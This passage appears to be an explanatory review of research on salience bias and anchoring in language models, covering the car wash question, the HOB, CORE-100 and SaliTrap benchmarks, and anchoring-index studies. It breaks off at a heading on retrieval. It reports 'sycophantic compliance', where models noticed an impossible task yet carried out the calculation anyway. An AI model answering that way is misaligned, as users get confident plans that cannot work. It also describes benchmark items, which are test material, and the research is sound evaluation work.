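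In February 2026, a Mastodon user called Kévin told four AI assistants that he wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all told him to walk. He should drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. The distance is irrelevant, since the answer would be the same at 5 kilometres.

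A few days later, Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reported a larger test by the AI company Opper. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On a single try, 11 of the 53 models correctly chose to drive. Over ten tries, only five chose it every time: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and the older 2.0 Flash Lite). Another 15 chose it on some tries, and 33 never did.

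The wrong answers mostly gave the same reasons, that 50 metres is a short walk and that driving wastes fuel. Claude Sonnet 4.5 considered that the car might have to go through the wash, then recommended walking anyway. Some of the right answers had no better reasoning. Two Perplexity models recommended driving because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. One of them made the same argument in all ten later tries but recommended walking each time.

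The data company Rapidata put the question to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose to drive. The rest, more than a quarter, made the same mistake as the models, although some may have clicked without thinking. The wording encourages this mistake, because someone who asks whether to walk or drive implies that either would do, and presumably mentions the distance because it matters.

### Changing the distance

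Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how the distance affects the answer by changing it in 14 steps, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. The revised version of their study covers seven open models, which anyone can download and run, so they could read the probabilities directly. They scored each prompt as

s = log P(walk) − log P(drive),

which is above zero when the model favours walking. For comparison, they ran the same distances with a trip to a coffee shop, where distance ought to decide the answer.

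For a model that understood both errands, s would start high for coffee and fall as the distance grew, but for the car wash it would be a flat line below zero, since the user has to drive whatever the distance. None of the models produced a flat line. Li and colleagues also tried a petrol station and a tyre shop, and in all 21 combinations of model and errand the curve closely followed the one for coffee, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.99.

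At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized model from Alibaba, put the odds of walking at about 4,400 to 1 for coffee and 130 to 1 for the car wash. It began to favour driving at 5 kilometres for coffee and at 2 kilometres for the car wash. The errand shifted the odds, but not nearly enough to change the model's answer at short distances.

A correlation of 0.80 or more is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it measures whether two curves rise and fall together, not how steep they are. Almost any two steadily falling curves would have a high correlation. The models' answers are better evidence. With the car wash 100 metres away, six of the seven models favoured walking in all six phrasings of the question. The seventh, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving in all six, but its curve also sloped with distance, and at 10 metres it gave walking a probability of about 11%. This slope may not be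 a mistake, because a model that assigned a small probability to the user not needing to bring the car would produce the same slope.

The tyre shop prompt is a questionable addition. The user has a flat tyre, and Li and colleagues count driving as correct, although elsewhere in the study they give driving on a flat tyre as an example of something a person can't do.

In the first version of the study, Li and colleagues emphasised a different result, that the distance had between 8.7 and 38 times as much influence as the goal. They had replaced the words for each in turn and compared how far s moved. In the revision, they report that this ratio depends heavily on the replacement. For GPT-OSS-20B, it is 1.3 with a blank, 2.2 with a vaguer phrase, and 14.7 with a phrase of opposite meaning. The original range matches the results for opposite meanings, where the goal went from washing the car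 to buying a coffee and the distance from 100 metres to 100 kilometres. A thousandfold increase in distance will naturally have a large effect. Li and colleagues now treat the ratio only as a rough sign that distance usually matters more than the goal.

Models can also follow an unstated requirement over a stated detail. In one set of prompts, a cheaper shop could not provide the service the user needed, and in another, the user had to get a large purchase home. The stated price or distance still affected the scores of the six models tested, but five of them chose the workable option at every price, and four did so at every distance.

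### Scoring the choice with and without the requirement

Li and colleagues wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 prompts, to test more kinds of choice. The tempting detail may be that an option is close, quick or cheap, or has a suitable-sounding name. The unstated requirement may be that an object is present, that a person can carry something, or that a shop is open. The requirement applies in 142 prompts, and another 141 are rewrites that remove it. For example, one user needs a car washed before a road trip, while in the rewrite the user is picking up a gift card from the car wash counter.

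Fourteen models answered each prompt ten times. On average, they were right 84% of the time when the requirement applied and 74% when it did not. When it applied, they did worst on questions like the original one, where something has to be at the destination. They got 62% of those right, compared with 82% to 93% for the other kinds of requirement.

The first version of the study reported that no model scored above 75%. A prompt counted as correct only if all ten answers were right, and the score combined prompts that have a hidden requirement with prompts that do not. According to the revision, this score does not measure how well models override a tempting detail.

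Li and colleagues also varied how tempting the detail was in 19 scenarios. Accuracy was 70% with a strong version, 76% with a medium one and 84% with a weak one. In the weak version of the car wash question, the car wash is two miles away, and most people would drive that far even without a car to wash. Accuracy may therefore have improved because the distance made driving the obvious choice, rather than because the models noticed the requirement more often when the detail was less distracting.

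The errors in the rewritten prompts are more surprising. Meta's Llama 4 Scout was right 81% of the time when the requirement applied but only 52% when it did not. It often chose the option that the requirement would have called for, such as driving, even when that was no longer necessary. A model that does this can answer questions like the car wash correctly without inferring that the car has to be there.

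Selectivity measures this. It is how much more often a model picks the action a requirement demands when the requirement applies than when it does not:

S = pA − pR

Here pA is how often the model picks the action when the requirement applies, and pR is how often it picks the same action after an edit removes the requirement. A model that always drives has pA = 1 and pR = 1, so its selectivity is 0. A perfect model has a selectivity of 1.

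Turning an HOB original into its rewrite takes about 18 small edits on average, and any of them could have changed the answer, so HOB is a poor basis for calculating selectivity. Li and colleagues therefore built a second test, CORE-100, from 100 much closer minimal pairs. The two versions in each pair have the same goal and the same two options, but differ by a single fact and by at most two words in length. Human raters had to agree on the better option in each version, and two auditors had to confirm that only the intended fact had changed.

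This design meets the conversational objection, because the tempting detail stays in both versions.

GPT-5.4 picked the demanded action 92% of the time when the requirement applied and 31% of the time when it did not, so its selectivity is 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61. The human raters' selectivity is 0.965 − 0.098 = 0.867, but this is somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to choose the scenarios. The table shows results for all ten models, collected in July 2026.

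| Model | pA | pR | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

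Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement that applied, but in 18% of its answers it acted on requirements that were absent. All ten models over-applied requirements more often than they missed them. The requirement they missed was again usually that something had to be at the destination. When the user asked about going across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, the models said to drive only 46% of the time on average. GPT-5.4 got 47% of the questions with this kind of requirement right, and every question of the other four kinds.

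A model may over-apply a requirement for reasons other than salience bias. It may prefer the more cautious option, or it may have seen the famous car wash question in training and learned that such questions have a catch. It could also be reacting to words such as "car wash" that appear in both versions, which would be a different kind of salience bias. CORE-100 can't distinguish between these explanations.

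The test shows fairly directly whether a detail affects choices merely by being in the prompt. Each scenario also has a version with a clause that states the requirement, such as that a couch is too heavy to carry, and another with a neutral clause of similar length in the same place. The neutral clause changed the rate of correct answers by between −0.023 and +0.001. Llama 4 Scout had plenty of room to get better or worse, but its rate changed by only 0.001 with the neutral clause, compared with a rise of 0.16 when the requirement was stated. An extra clause therefore had almost no effect unless its content was relevant. A longer passage might have a larger effect, and a test that counts choices can miss small shifts in probability.

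The automatic grader made a mistake similar to the models'. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mark 480 answers whose correctness they already knew. When its instructions described only the question and the correct answer, it marked all 480 correctly. When they also described the scenario's requirement, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong in the versions where the requirement no longer applied. The instructions came close to instructing it to enforce the requirement, which partly explains the errors. An automatic grader with the wrong notes could make a model look much worse than it is.

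### Impossible tasks full of numbers

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses the term salience bias only for cases like these, in which stated details distract a model from an unstated requirement. Each of the 1,145 items in its SaliTrap test asks for help with something impossible. In one, a worker has to move 300 kilograms of sand to a site 120 metres away, using a funnel that has to stay open at the bottom. Each load is limited to 8 kilograms and each trip costs 8 yuan. The user asks how many trips the job will take and what it will cost. A model that just does the arithmetic will answer 38 trips and 304 yuan, overlooking that the sand would fall out of the funnel.

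Other items involve a compass in a powerful magnetic field, a plan to start studying for an exam that is already over, and a supermarket customer who wants to pay with amusement-park tokens. Each item contains six distracting numbers on average. An answer passes only if it says early that the task is impossible and does not then carry it out.

Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, avoiding the trap in 54.8% of items. Eight models avoided it in less than 30%. The table lists the percentages for some of them.

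| Model | Avoided the trap | Noticed early but carried on | Noticed late or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8 | 13.5 | 31.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5 | 21.7 | 32.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.5 | 13.2 | 41.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.2 | 21.1 | 37.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.7 | 22.9 | 49.4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1 | 44.0 | 28.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 23.8 | 16.1 | 59.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.4 | 33.2 | 51.8 |

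Wu and colleagues describe the last group as answers that express no doubt about the task, but the published figures add up to more than 100% unless that group also includes answers that mention the problem only late.

GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, avoided the trap half as often as Claude Opus 4.7, but it noticed the problem early slightly more often (71% of items versus 68%, middle column). The models differed in what they did next. An answer that says "a funnel won't hold sand, but at 8 kilograms a load you would need 38 trips" fails the test even though it includes the warning. Wu and colleagues call this sycophantic compliance, and it seems closer to excessive helpfulness than to overlooking the requirement.

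These percentages don't measure how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues kept items that caused failures. They tried each candidate item on one of four models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek R1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro). If the model spotted the trap, another model rewrote the item to hide it better. If the model failed and the wording sounded natural enough, the item could go into the test. All four models were then among the 12 tested. Claude Opus 4.7 also did the rewriting and judged the answers during construction, so its first place is hard to interpret.

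SaliTrap also has no control items with feasible tasks, so a model that called every request impossible would get a perfect score, and selectivity can't be calculated. Each item would need to be paired with one that has the same numbers but a feasible task, such as moving the sand in a bucket. Without these pairs, it is also hard to judge prompt fixes that raise SaliTrap scores, since they may only make models more likely to call any request impossible. Similar fixes raised some HOB scores but hardly improved selectivity on CORE-100.

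Some of the traps are debatable. For example, the student who plans to study for an exam that has already taken place also lists the registration fee for a retake. A helpful reader might reasonably assume the student means to retake the exam for a better grade, and plan for that.

Models avoided fewer traps when an item contained more numbers, and this was true for all four types of trap. Wu and colleagues illustrate the idea with a simple formula, in which the odds of noticing the problem are

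odds = exp(μ − λ₁ − λ₂ − … − λₘ).

Here μ is the strength of the evidence that something is wrong, and each λ is how much one of the m numbers draws attention away. A number with λ = 0.7 would halve the odds. The formula assumes that numbers never help, so it can't be evidence that they do harm. Wu and colleagues present it only as one possible account. The data are also weaker than they look, because items with more numbers differ in other ways too and are probably longer and more complicated. A counterfactual test would add numbers to the same item one at a time.

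Wu and colleagues then tested whether the models lacked the relevant knowledge or failed to use it. For each of four models, they took the cases where it had noticed the problem but carried on, and asked again in three ways. They added a mild note that the task might be impossible, told the model outright that the question was a trap, or removed the story and its numbers and asked only about the underlying fact. When asked only about the fact, the models gave a fully correct response in 90% to 97% of cases. The mild note worked in 93% to 99% of cases for GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2, 90% for DeepSeek R1 and 60% for Claude Opus 4.6.

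Wu and colleagues conclude that the framing of the task suppresses knowledge the models have. That is plausible, but they retested only the easiest cases, answers that had already mentioned the problem, so the models evidently knew about it. They did not retest the more interesting cases, in which the model never mentioned it. A companion to the CORE-100 study provides better support. In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) found signs of the requirement inside two open models that did not always act on it.

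### Two tests that rank the same models differently

Four models were tested on both CORE-100 and SaliTrap, and their results on the two differed widely. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest selectivity on CORE-100 and recognised 99% of the requirements that applied, but it avoided only 14% of the traps on SaliTrap, fewer than all but two other models. Claude Opus 4.6 had lower selectivity but avoided three times as many traps. GPT-5.4 had the lowest selectivity of the four but came second on SaliTrap.

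Part of the reason is that the two tests involve different tasks. In CORE-100, the model chooses between two options, and at least one of them works. In SaliTrap, it has to refuse a detailed request from someone who plainly wants a calculation. DeepSeek V4 Pro noticed a third of the traps early and did the calculation anyway, a kind of failure that can't happen in CORE-100. The SaliTrap items are also in Chinese, contain more numbers, and were selected in a search for questions that models get wrong.

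CORE-100 is the better evidence on why models go wrong, because it changes one fact at a time and checks whether models over-apply requirements. SaliTrap is useful because users sometimes ask for detailed plans that can't work, and a forced choice between two options shows little about how a model will respond to them. Neither test gives much support to the idea that a detail changes the answer merely by being in the prompt, because the details they use would normally be relevant. The distance to a car wash usually matters when deciding whether to drive, and the numbers in SaliTrap are ones a person would need if the task were possible.

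### How late-2026 models do

The models in these two studies are now at least a generation behind the best. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) report that newer models make far fewer mistakes on simple questions, though they are not completely reliable. The test, which Google researchers published in November 2026, has 544 questions that people find easy, in groups of four close variants, and about 58% of the questions include an image. Kelly and colleagues ran each question six times on 18 models.

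The five best models gave the right answer 96% to 98% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would get all 16 answers right for a group of four questions, each answered four times. On this measure the same five models averaged 86%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%. Because small error rates add up over 16 answers, Claude Opus 5.5 was 29 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on complete sets, though less than 7 points behind on single answers.

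Most of the remaining errors have little to do with salience bias. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of wrong answers to misreading an image, for example by miscounting objects. The errors most like the car wash mistake make up 8% of wrong answers and under 1% of all answers in the test. In these, the model accepted a false premise or answered the familiar version of a question and missed a changed detail, such as an altered condition in a well-known riddle. The shares are approximate because a language model assigned the causes.

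In the riddle errors, unlike the car wash error, the changed detail is in the prompt, but the model gives it too little weight compared with the answer it has memorised. If mentioning a detail were enough to make it influential, this mistake should be rare.

Like SaliTrap, Humanity's First Exam consists of questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so its error rates are probably higher than those on ordinary easy questions. But 16 of the 18 models came out after Kelly and colleagues finished collecting the questions, which makes the comparison fairer than one that includes the models used for selection. More reasoning helped Gemini 4 Carbon, whose score for complete sets of mathematical and rule-following questions rose from 55% at low effort to 98% at high effort. These results showed no sign of the harm that longer reasoning did to Claude Opus 4 on simple counting questions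 with distractors.

Unstated requirements still cause trouble in longer tasks. *FDE-Gym* (2026) compares work tasks in which the prompt states the rules with versions in which the model has to find them. On 20 tasks, the scores of the three leading models fell from between 0.73 and 0.82 to between 0.39 and 0.62 when the rules were left out. The missing rules were the main difficulty, since making the request vague or misleading as well lowered scores by only another 0.04 on average, which could be due to chance.

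Current models also differ widely in whether they act on a problem that nobody has pointed out. In *EnigmaForge* (2026), a model has to work out the facts of a story and take the action they call for, sometimes without being asked a question. Without the question, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 80% of cases, the same as its overall rate. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in only 22%, although it ranked second among the models at working out the facts. Here too, a model could have the relevant information and still not use it. But neither *FDE-Gym* nor *EnigmaForge* compares prompts with and without a tempting detail, so these failures can't be attributed to salience bias in particular.

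## Anchoring experiments with numbers mentioned before an estimate

The number in an anchoring experiment can be completely random, unlike the distance to a car wash. If "The slot machine stopped on 114" changes a model's estimate of a pelican's weight, the change is hard to explain as a reasonable inference.

### The test and the anchoring index

Most studies of models adapt the design that Tversky and Kahneman used with their wheel of fortune. The model gives an estimate after each of two prompts, which are identical except that one contains a low anchor and the other a high one. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, presented the anchor in two ways. In 60 questions, the model first made a comparison, such as whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then gave an estimate. In another 40, a sentence with a random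 number, like the one about the slot machine, came before the question. They ran each version of a prompt 100 times, which would not work with people because they would remember their earlier answers.

The usual measure is the anchoring index:

index = (mean estimate after high anchor − mean estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means that the anchor made no difference, an index of 1 means that the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors, and a negative index means that the estimates moved away from the anchors. Many studies use medians instead of means to limit the effect of a few extreme answers. In the wheel of fortune experiment, anchors of 10 and 65 led to median estimates of 25 and 45, which gives an index of 20/55, or about 0.36.

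For an example with a model, one prompt in Valencia-Clavijo (2025), *Anchors in the Machine*, mentions a wheel that shows 10, asks whether the percentage of South American countries in the UN is more or less than 10, and then asks for an estimate. Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, gave an average of 23.43% when the number was 10 and 52.13% when it was 65. Its index is

(52.13 − 23.43) / (65 − 10) = 28.70 / 55 ≈ 0.52.

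If the question is about the share of UN members that are South American, the correct answer is about 6%. The model overestimated after both anchors, but by much more after the high one.

### Results from older models

*Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (Lou and Sun, 2024), one of the early studies, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. According to *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026), Lou and Sun found that the stronger models were still anchored, and that neither step-by-step reasoning nor an instruction to ignore the anchor solved the problem. But some of the anchors were hints presented as facts or expert opinions, and a model has good reason to change its estimate when given an expert's opinion.

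This objection doesn't apply to the random numbers Huang and colleagues used. The table shows some of their results. They counted a comparison question as anchored if the high and low anchors produced significantly different answers and the index was above 0.4. They counted a random number as having an effect if it changed the answers significantly and by more than 20% on average.

| Model | Average index, comparison questions | Comparison questions anchored (%) | Questions affected by a random number (%) |
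|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 31.7 | 15.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning on | 0.32 | 33.3 | 5.0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 36.7 | 12.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 38.3 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 48.3 | 20.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.61 | 63.0 | 34.2 |

For every model here, comparison questions had an effect more often than random numbers did. This fits the view that a detail has to look relevant to affect an answer, since asking whether the answer is above or below 2,500 makes 2,500 sound plausible. The evidence is indirect, though, because the two sets contain different questions and use different measures. The measure for random numbers ignores direction, so it would also count an answer that moved away from the number. Huang and colleagues also chose questions that models did not already know the answers to, which probably raised all the figures.

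Valencia-Clavijo tested six small open models, released between 2019 and 2024, for shifts in probability that a sample of answers might miss. For each prompt, Valencia-Clavijo calculated the probability of every answer from 0% to 100%, rescaled the probabilities to add up to one, and used them to compute a weighted average answer. The prompts came in ten pairs, and the two anchors in each pair were 55 points apart. The high anchor gave the higher average in 58 of the 60 combinations of model and prompt pair.

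The size of the shift varied greatly. Llama-2-7B's average rose by 53 points in one case and fell by 6 in another. With anchors of 10 and 65, the typical model's estimate rose by about 7 points, an index of only 0.13. Some of the models' estimates seem to reflect very little knowledge of the subject. GPT-2's averages were all between 37% and 59%, close to the 50% expected if every answer were equally likely. Valencia-Clavijo acknowledges a problem with the significance tests, which treat the 101 possible answers as separate observations. The consistent direction of the shifts is therefore more convincing than the p-values.

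In these prompts the random number appears twice, once on the wheel and once in the comparison question. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) removed the comparison and put a sentence about a slot machine before each of 100 multiple-choice questions. As a better control, they used the same sentence with a string of Xs in place of the number, so any difference must come from the number and not from the extra sentence.

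The answers of all four models tested, which had 7 or 8 billion parameters, moved towards the anchor. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the low anchor lowered the average answer by 14% of the range between the options, and the high anchor raised it by 20%. The anchors were options near the ends of that range, so the sum of the two shifts, about 0.34, approximates the anchoring index. For the two Llama models, the index was about 0.08.

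This is fairly good evidence that a random number can change an answer merely by being in the prompt, at least in small models from 2024. Contextual entrainment is the simplest explanation, since the sentence repeats one of the nine options and the Xs do not, but it can't be the whole explanation. When Owusu and colleagues offered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct only two options, a high anchor lowered its average answer by 42% of the range, which would not happen if repeating a number always made it more probable.

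### When the number deserves some weight

A colleague's estimate is also a number mentioned before one's own, and ignoring it would usually be a mistake. Suppose a forecaster's own estimate is typically off by σ and the colleague's by τ, and that their errors are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low. The best combination of the two is

(1 − w) × own estimate + w × colleague's estimate, where w = σ² / (σ² + τ²).

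If the colleague's number rises by 10, the combined estimate should rise by 10w, so the correct anchoring index is w. With typical errors of 30 for the forecaster and 15 for the colleague, w is 900 / (900 + 225) = 0.8. A slot machine's number contains no information about the answer, so its w is 0 however unsure the forecaster is.

An anchoring index of 0.5 is clearly a mistake when the number comes from a slot machine, but when it comes from a colleague, 0.5 could be too high, too low or exactly right. Random anchors therefore make errors easier to identify, but they hardly ever appear in real prompts, which are more likely to mention an asking price or last year's budget.

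Jhang compared the two kinds of anchor directly, using 50 factual questions and models current in late 2026. The anchors were 1.5 times the true answer and the true answer divided by 1.5. Some prompts attributed the number to an unrelated random-number generator and asked whether the answer was higher or lower. Others attributed the same number to a reliable reference. Jhang calculated the index from the logarithms of the estimates and anchors, so it measures ratios.

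With random numbers, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had small indices, and Sonnet 5.5 showed no reliable anchoring in the formal test. The index was 0.039 for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, but 0.946 for the much smaller Qwen3-8B with reasoning turned off. The high anchor is 2.25 times the low one, so an index of 0.039 means estimates were about 3% higher after the high anchor than after the low one (2.25^0.039 ≈ 1.03), and 0.946 means they were more than twice as high (2.25^0.946 ≈ 2.15).

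The result for GPT-6.1 Sol is weak evidence of how it would treat an anchor when unsure of the answer. Jhang left it out of the formal test because it could already answer too many of the trial questions. The anchors from the "reliable" source were always wrong by half or a third, so a model that could already answer the question was right to ignore them too.

Another of Jhang's experiments, on everyday decisions, shows the effect of a good reason more clearly. The models estimated the probability that one of two options was better for a person. When the prompt said that an independent adviser had reviewed the person's circumstances and recommended an option, every model's estimate moved towards that option by at least 5 percentage points. When the prompt said that an option had been randomly assigned as the current arrangement or the default, the formal tests found no reliable effect, though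 Jhang points out that this does not prove there was none.

### Confidence matters more than accuracy

Whether a model yields to an anchor seems to depend on how strongly it favours its own answer, not on whether that answer is correct. In *Anchoring depends on confidence and post-training in language models* (2026), Owusu and Feldman reported that models can resist anchors when they are confidently wrong, and that unsure models remain susceptible even when they are accurate. A model's accuracy on ordinary questions is therefore a poor guide to how it will respond to an irrelevant number.

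The formula for combining estimates predicts this pattern when the anchor is useful, because an unsure forecaster should give more weight to a colleague's estimate. A model that treated every number as a colleague's estimate would show the same pattern with numbers from a slot machine.

However, merely mentioning a number could produce much the same pattern. Suppose that mentioning a number adds 1.0 to the log-odds of that answer, whatever the model knows. An unsure model that gave the answer a probability of 11% would then give it 25%, while a confident model that gave it 1% would give it less than 3%. So we can't tell from the confidence result whether the model took the number as evidence or just gave it a fixed boost.

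### Have models memorised the classic questions?

Anchoring experiments are famous, and training data presumably contains many descriptions of them. This could distort a test in two ways. The training data may include the answer to the question, so the model can give it without relying on the anchor. It may also include the experiment's result, which the model could reproduce without being susceptible to anchors in general.

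Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, gave gpt-oss-120b textbook questions and new ones about invented quantities. The median index was exactly 0 on the textbook questions. On the invented quantities, it was between 0.90 and 1.01, so the model roughly repeated the number it had been given. Whether the model appears immune to anchors therefore depends on which type of question is used.

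The high figure is not necessarily evidence of bias. Bose notes that the anchor was the only information available about an invented quantity, so using it may have been rational. In the formula, a model with no estimate of its own has a very large σ, so w is close to 1 if the anchor contains any information at all. Questions about things the model partly knows would be a better test, but Bose has not yet tried them.

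Bose also checked whether the model was acting out a known result by telling it in some prompts that it was taking part in a study of anchoring bias. This raised the index for invented quantities only slightly, from 0.95 to 1.01, and left it at 0 for the textbook questions. Naming the experiment had a much larger effect in a test based on Solomon Asch's studies of conformity, in which people often agreed with a group that gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. Gpt-oss-120b never agreed with the group in an unlabelled version of the task, but it did 83% of the time when the prompt named the experiment. Since the model can evidently reproduce a famous result when prompted, the small effect of mentioning anchoring is stronger evidence that it wasn't acting out that result.

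Valencia-Clavijo excluded Tversky and Kahneman's question about African countries from the main analysis because the models might have memorised it, but still reported the results. Gemma-2B's averages were 25.7% after the low anchor and 52.5% after the high one, not far from the human medians of 25% and 45%. Memorisation may not explain this similarity, because the model's averages were almost the same (23.4% and 52.1%) for South American countries, where there was no famous result to memorise. Llama-2-7B gave 0.1% and 63%, far from the human medians.

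### Longer reasoning

Psychologists often attribute anchoring to quick, intuitive judgment, which careful thought can correct. If a model's written reasoning works like careful thought, more reasoning should weaken an anchor's effect. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested this prediction for anchoring and five other biases.

Kraishan took 30 short management scenarios from an existing benchmark, five for each of six biases. Each scenario has a control version and a version that adds something to trigger the bias, such as a number before an estimate. Seven models from four families (Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen) answered each version ten times, choosing an option on a 7-point or 11-point scale. Reasoning models did so with limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens. The experiment used 12,350 calls in total, including those for an extra version of the anchoring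 scenarios that tested a remedy.

The score for each scenario is

s = k × (average option with the trigger − average option without it) / (n − 1),

where n is the number of options and k is +1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the direction expected of people. Kraishan averaged the scores over all models and reasoning limits.

| Bias | What it does in people | Average score |
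|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | An earlier number pulls an estimate towards it | +0.163 |
| Availability | Things that come to mind easily seem more likely | −0.035 |
| Escalation of commitment | People persist with a choice because they already made it | −0.070 |
| Confirmation bias | People favour evidence for what they already believe | −0.139 |
| Framing | Describing the same outcome as a gain or a loss changes the choice | −0.336 |
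| Loss aversion | Losses count for more than equal gains | −0.586 |

Anchoring was the only bias in the human direction, and every model showed it. A score of 0.163 is a shift of about one option on a 7-point scale, or 1.6 options on an 11-point scale. The score is not an anchoring index, because it is not divided by the distance between two anchors. Of the five negative results, only framing was reliable across scenarios. Loss aversion had a large average, but its results varied widely between scenarios.

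The standardised effect for anchoring was d = 1.89, meaning that the average score was 1.89 times the standard deviation of the scores. This mainly shows that the shift was consistent. The 85 scores came from the same five scenarios, repeated with different models and reasoning limits, so Kraishan tested significance on the five scenario averages. The effect remained significant (p = 0.037 after correcting for the number of biases tested), but five scenarios are too few to show how strong anchoring is in management decisions generally. The number in a management scenario may also look like a suggestion, unlike a number from a slot machine.

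More reasoning did not reliably reduce anchoring or any other bias tested. But Kraishan recorded the tokens the models used and found that the limits did not always control how much they reasoned. The limits worked as intended only for Claude Haiku 4.5, which averaged 0, 437, 575 and 620 tokens at the four settings. GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every setting above zero. DeepSeek-R1 and the reasoning version of Qwen3 could not run without reasoning, and often exceeded the lowest limit. Kraishan therefore compared each model's scores with the tokens it actually used. For Claude, the average size of the shift across all six biases did not change reliably between no reasoning and about 800 tokens.

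Reasoning models were also no less biased overall than similar models without reasoning. This seems to conflict with Huang and colleagues, whose two reasoning models had the lowest rates of anchoring, at 22% and 25% of all questions. But GPT-4o was close behind at 27%, and the models in that study differed in much more than reasoning. Kraishan's comparison is better evidence about reasoning itself because it tested the same Claude and GPT models with reasoning on and off. Its main weakness is its narrow range. It provides little evidence about models that reason for tens of thousands of tokens, and all seven models are now well behind the best.

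### How much depends on the design

A researcher can get almost any result by choosing which version of the test to run. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, combined nine models with three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and the answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, which made 2,430 defensible versions of the experiment. The anchoring index ranged from below 0 to above 1. Vaccaro argues that researchers should commit to their choices before collecting data, since they could otherwise report only the versions that gave the result they wanted.

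The spread is compatible with a real anchoring effect. Some variation is natural because each version used only one model and one question, and a model that knows the answer to one question may be unsure about another. The index also exaggerates random variation when the two anchors are close together. If the average estimates differ by 5 through chance alone, the index is 0.05 with anchors 100 apart but 0.5 with anchors 10 apart.

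Anchoring in models is hard to compare with anchoring in people. Vaccaro puts the typical human anchoring index at 0.3 to 0.6, and Huang and colleagues put it at 0.4 to 0.6, but the people in those studies usually answered different questions from the models. *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (Suri and colleagues, 2023) tested both people and ChatGPT, and Valencia-Clavijo reports that estimates shifted with the anchor. Bose suggests that the effect differs in pattern as well as size. People are moderately anchored even when they know something about the answer, while gpt-oss-120b either ignored the anchor or adopted it almost completely.

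### Prices, forecasts and scores

In practical tasks, the anchor usually carries some information. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied anchoring in simulated price negotiations and found no significant link between a model's assigned personality and its susceptibility to anchoring. Jhang notes that reasoning models were less anchored in these negotiations, unlike in Kraishan's scenarios. But some movement towards an opening offer is sensible, because the offer is evidence of what the other side might accept. Nguyen (2024) tested anchoring in financial forecasts, where a previous figure may be similarly informative.

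Researchers now often use models instead of human judges to grade other models' work, and anchors can affect these grades too. Stureborg and colleagues (2024) had models rate several qualities of the same text and found that earlier ratings influenced later ones. Some influence is reasonable here too, because a clearly written text is more likely to be well organised. The influence is a bias only if changing the earlier score, while keeping the text the same, changes the later score by more than the link between the two qualities justifies.

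Chen and colleagues (2024) had models judge how relevant a series of documents was to a search, and found that the scores given to earlier documents affected the scores of later ones. This is harder to defend as a sensible use of information, because one document's score is normally little evidence of the next one's relevance. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) reports that numeric anchors also distort tests that count errors to measure how well models detect them.

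## Retrieval experiments with documents that do not answer the question

In most of the experiments so far, a researcher chose the irrelevant detail. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step adds it automatically. The system looks up passages related to the user's question, puts them in the prompt, and has the model answer from them. This gives the model access to recent or private information and usually improves its answers. But many of the passages don't contain the answer, and they look much more relevant than a sentence about a slot machine because the search selects text that resembles the question.

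### How unhelpful passages get into the prompt

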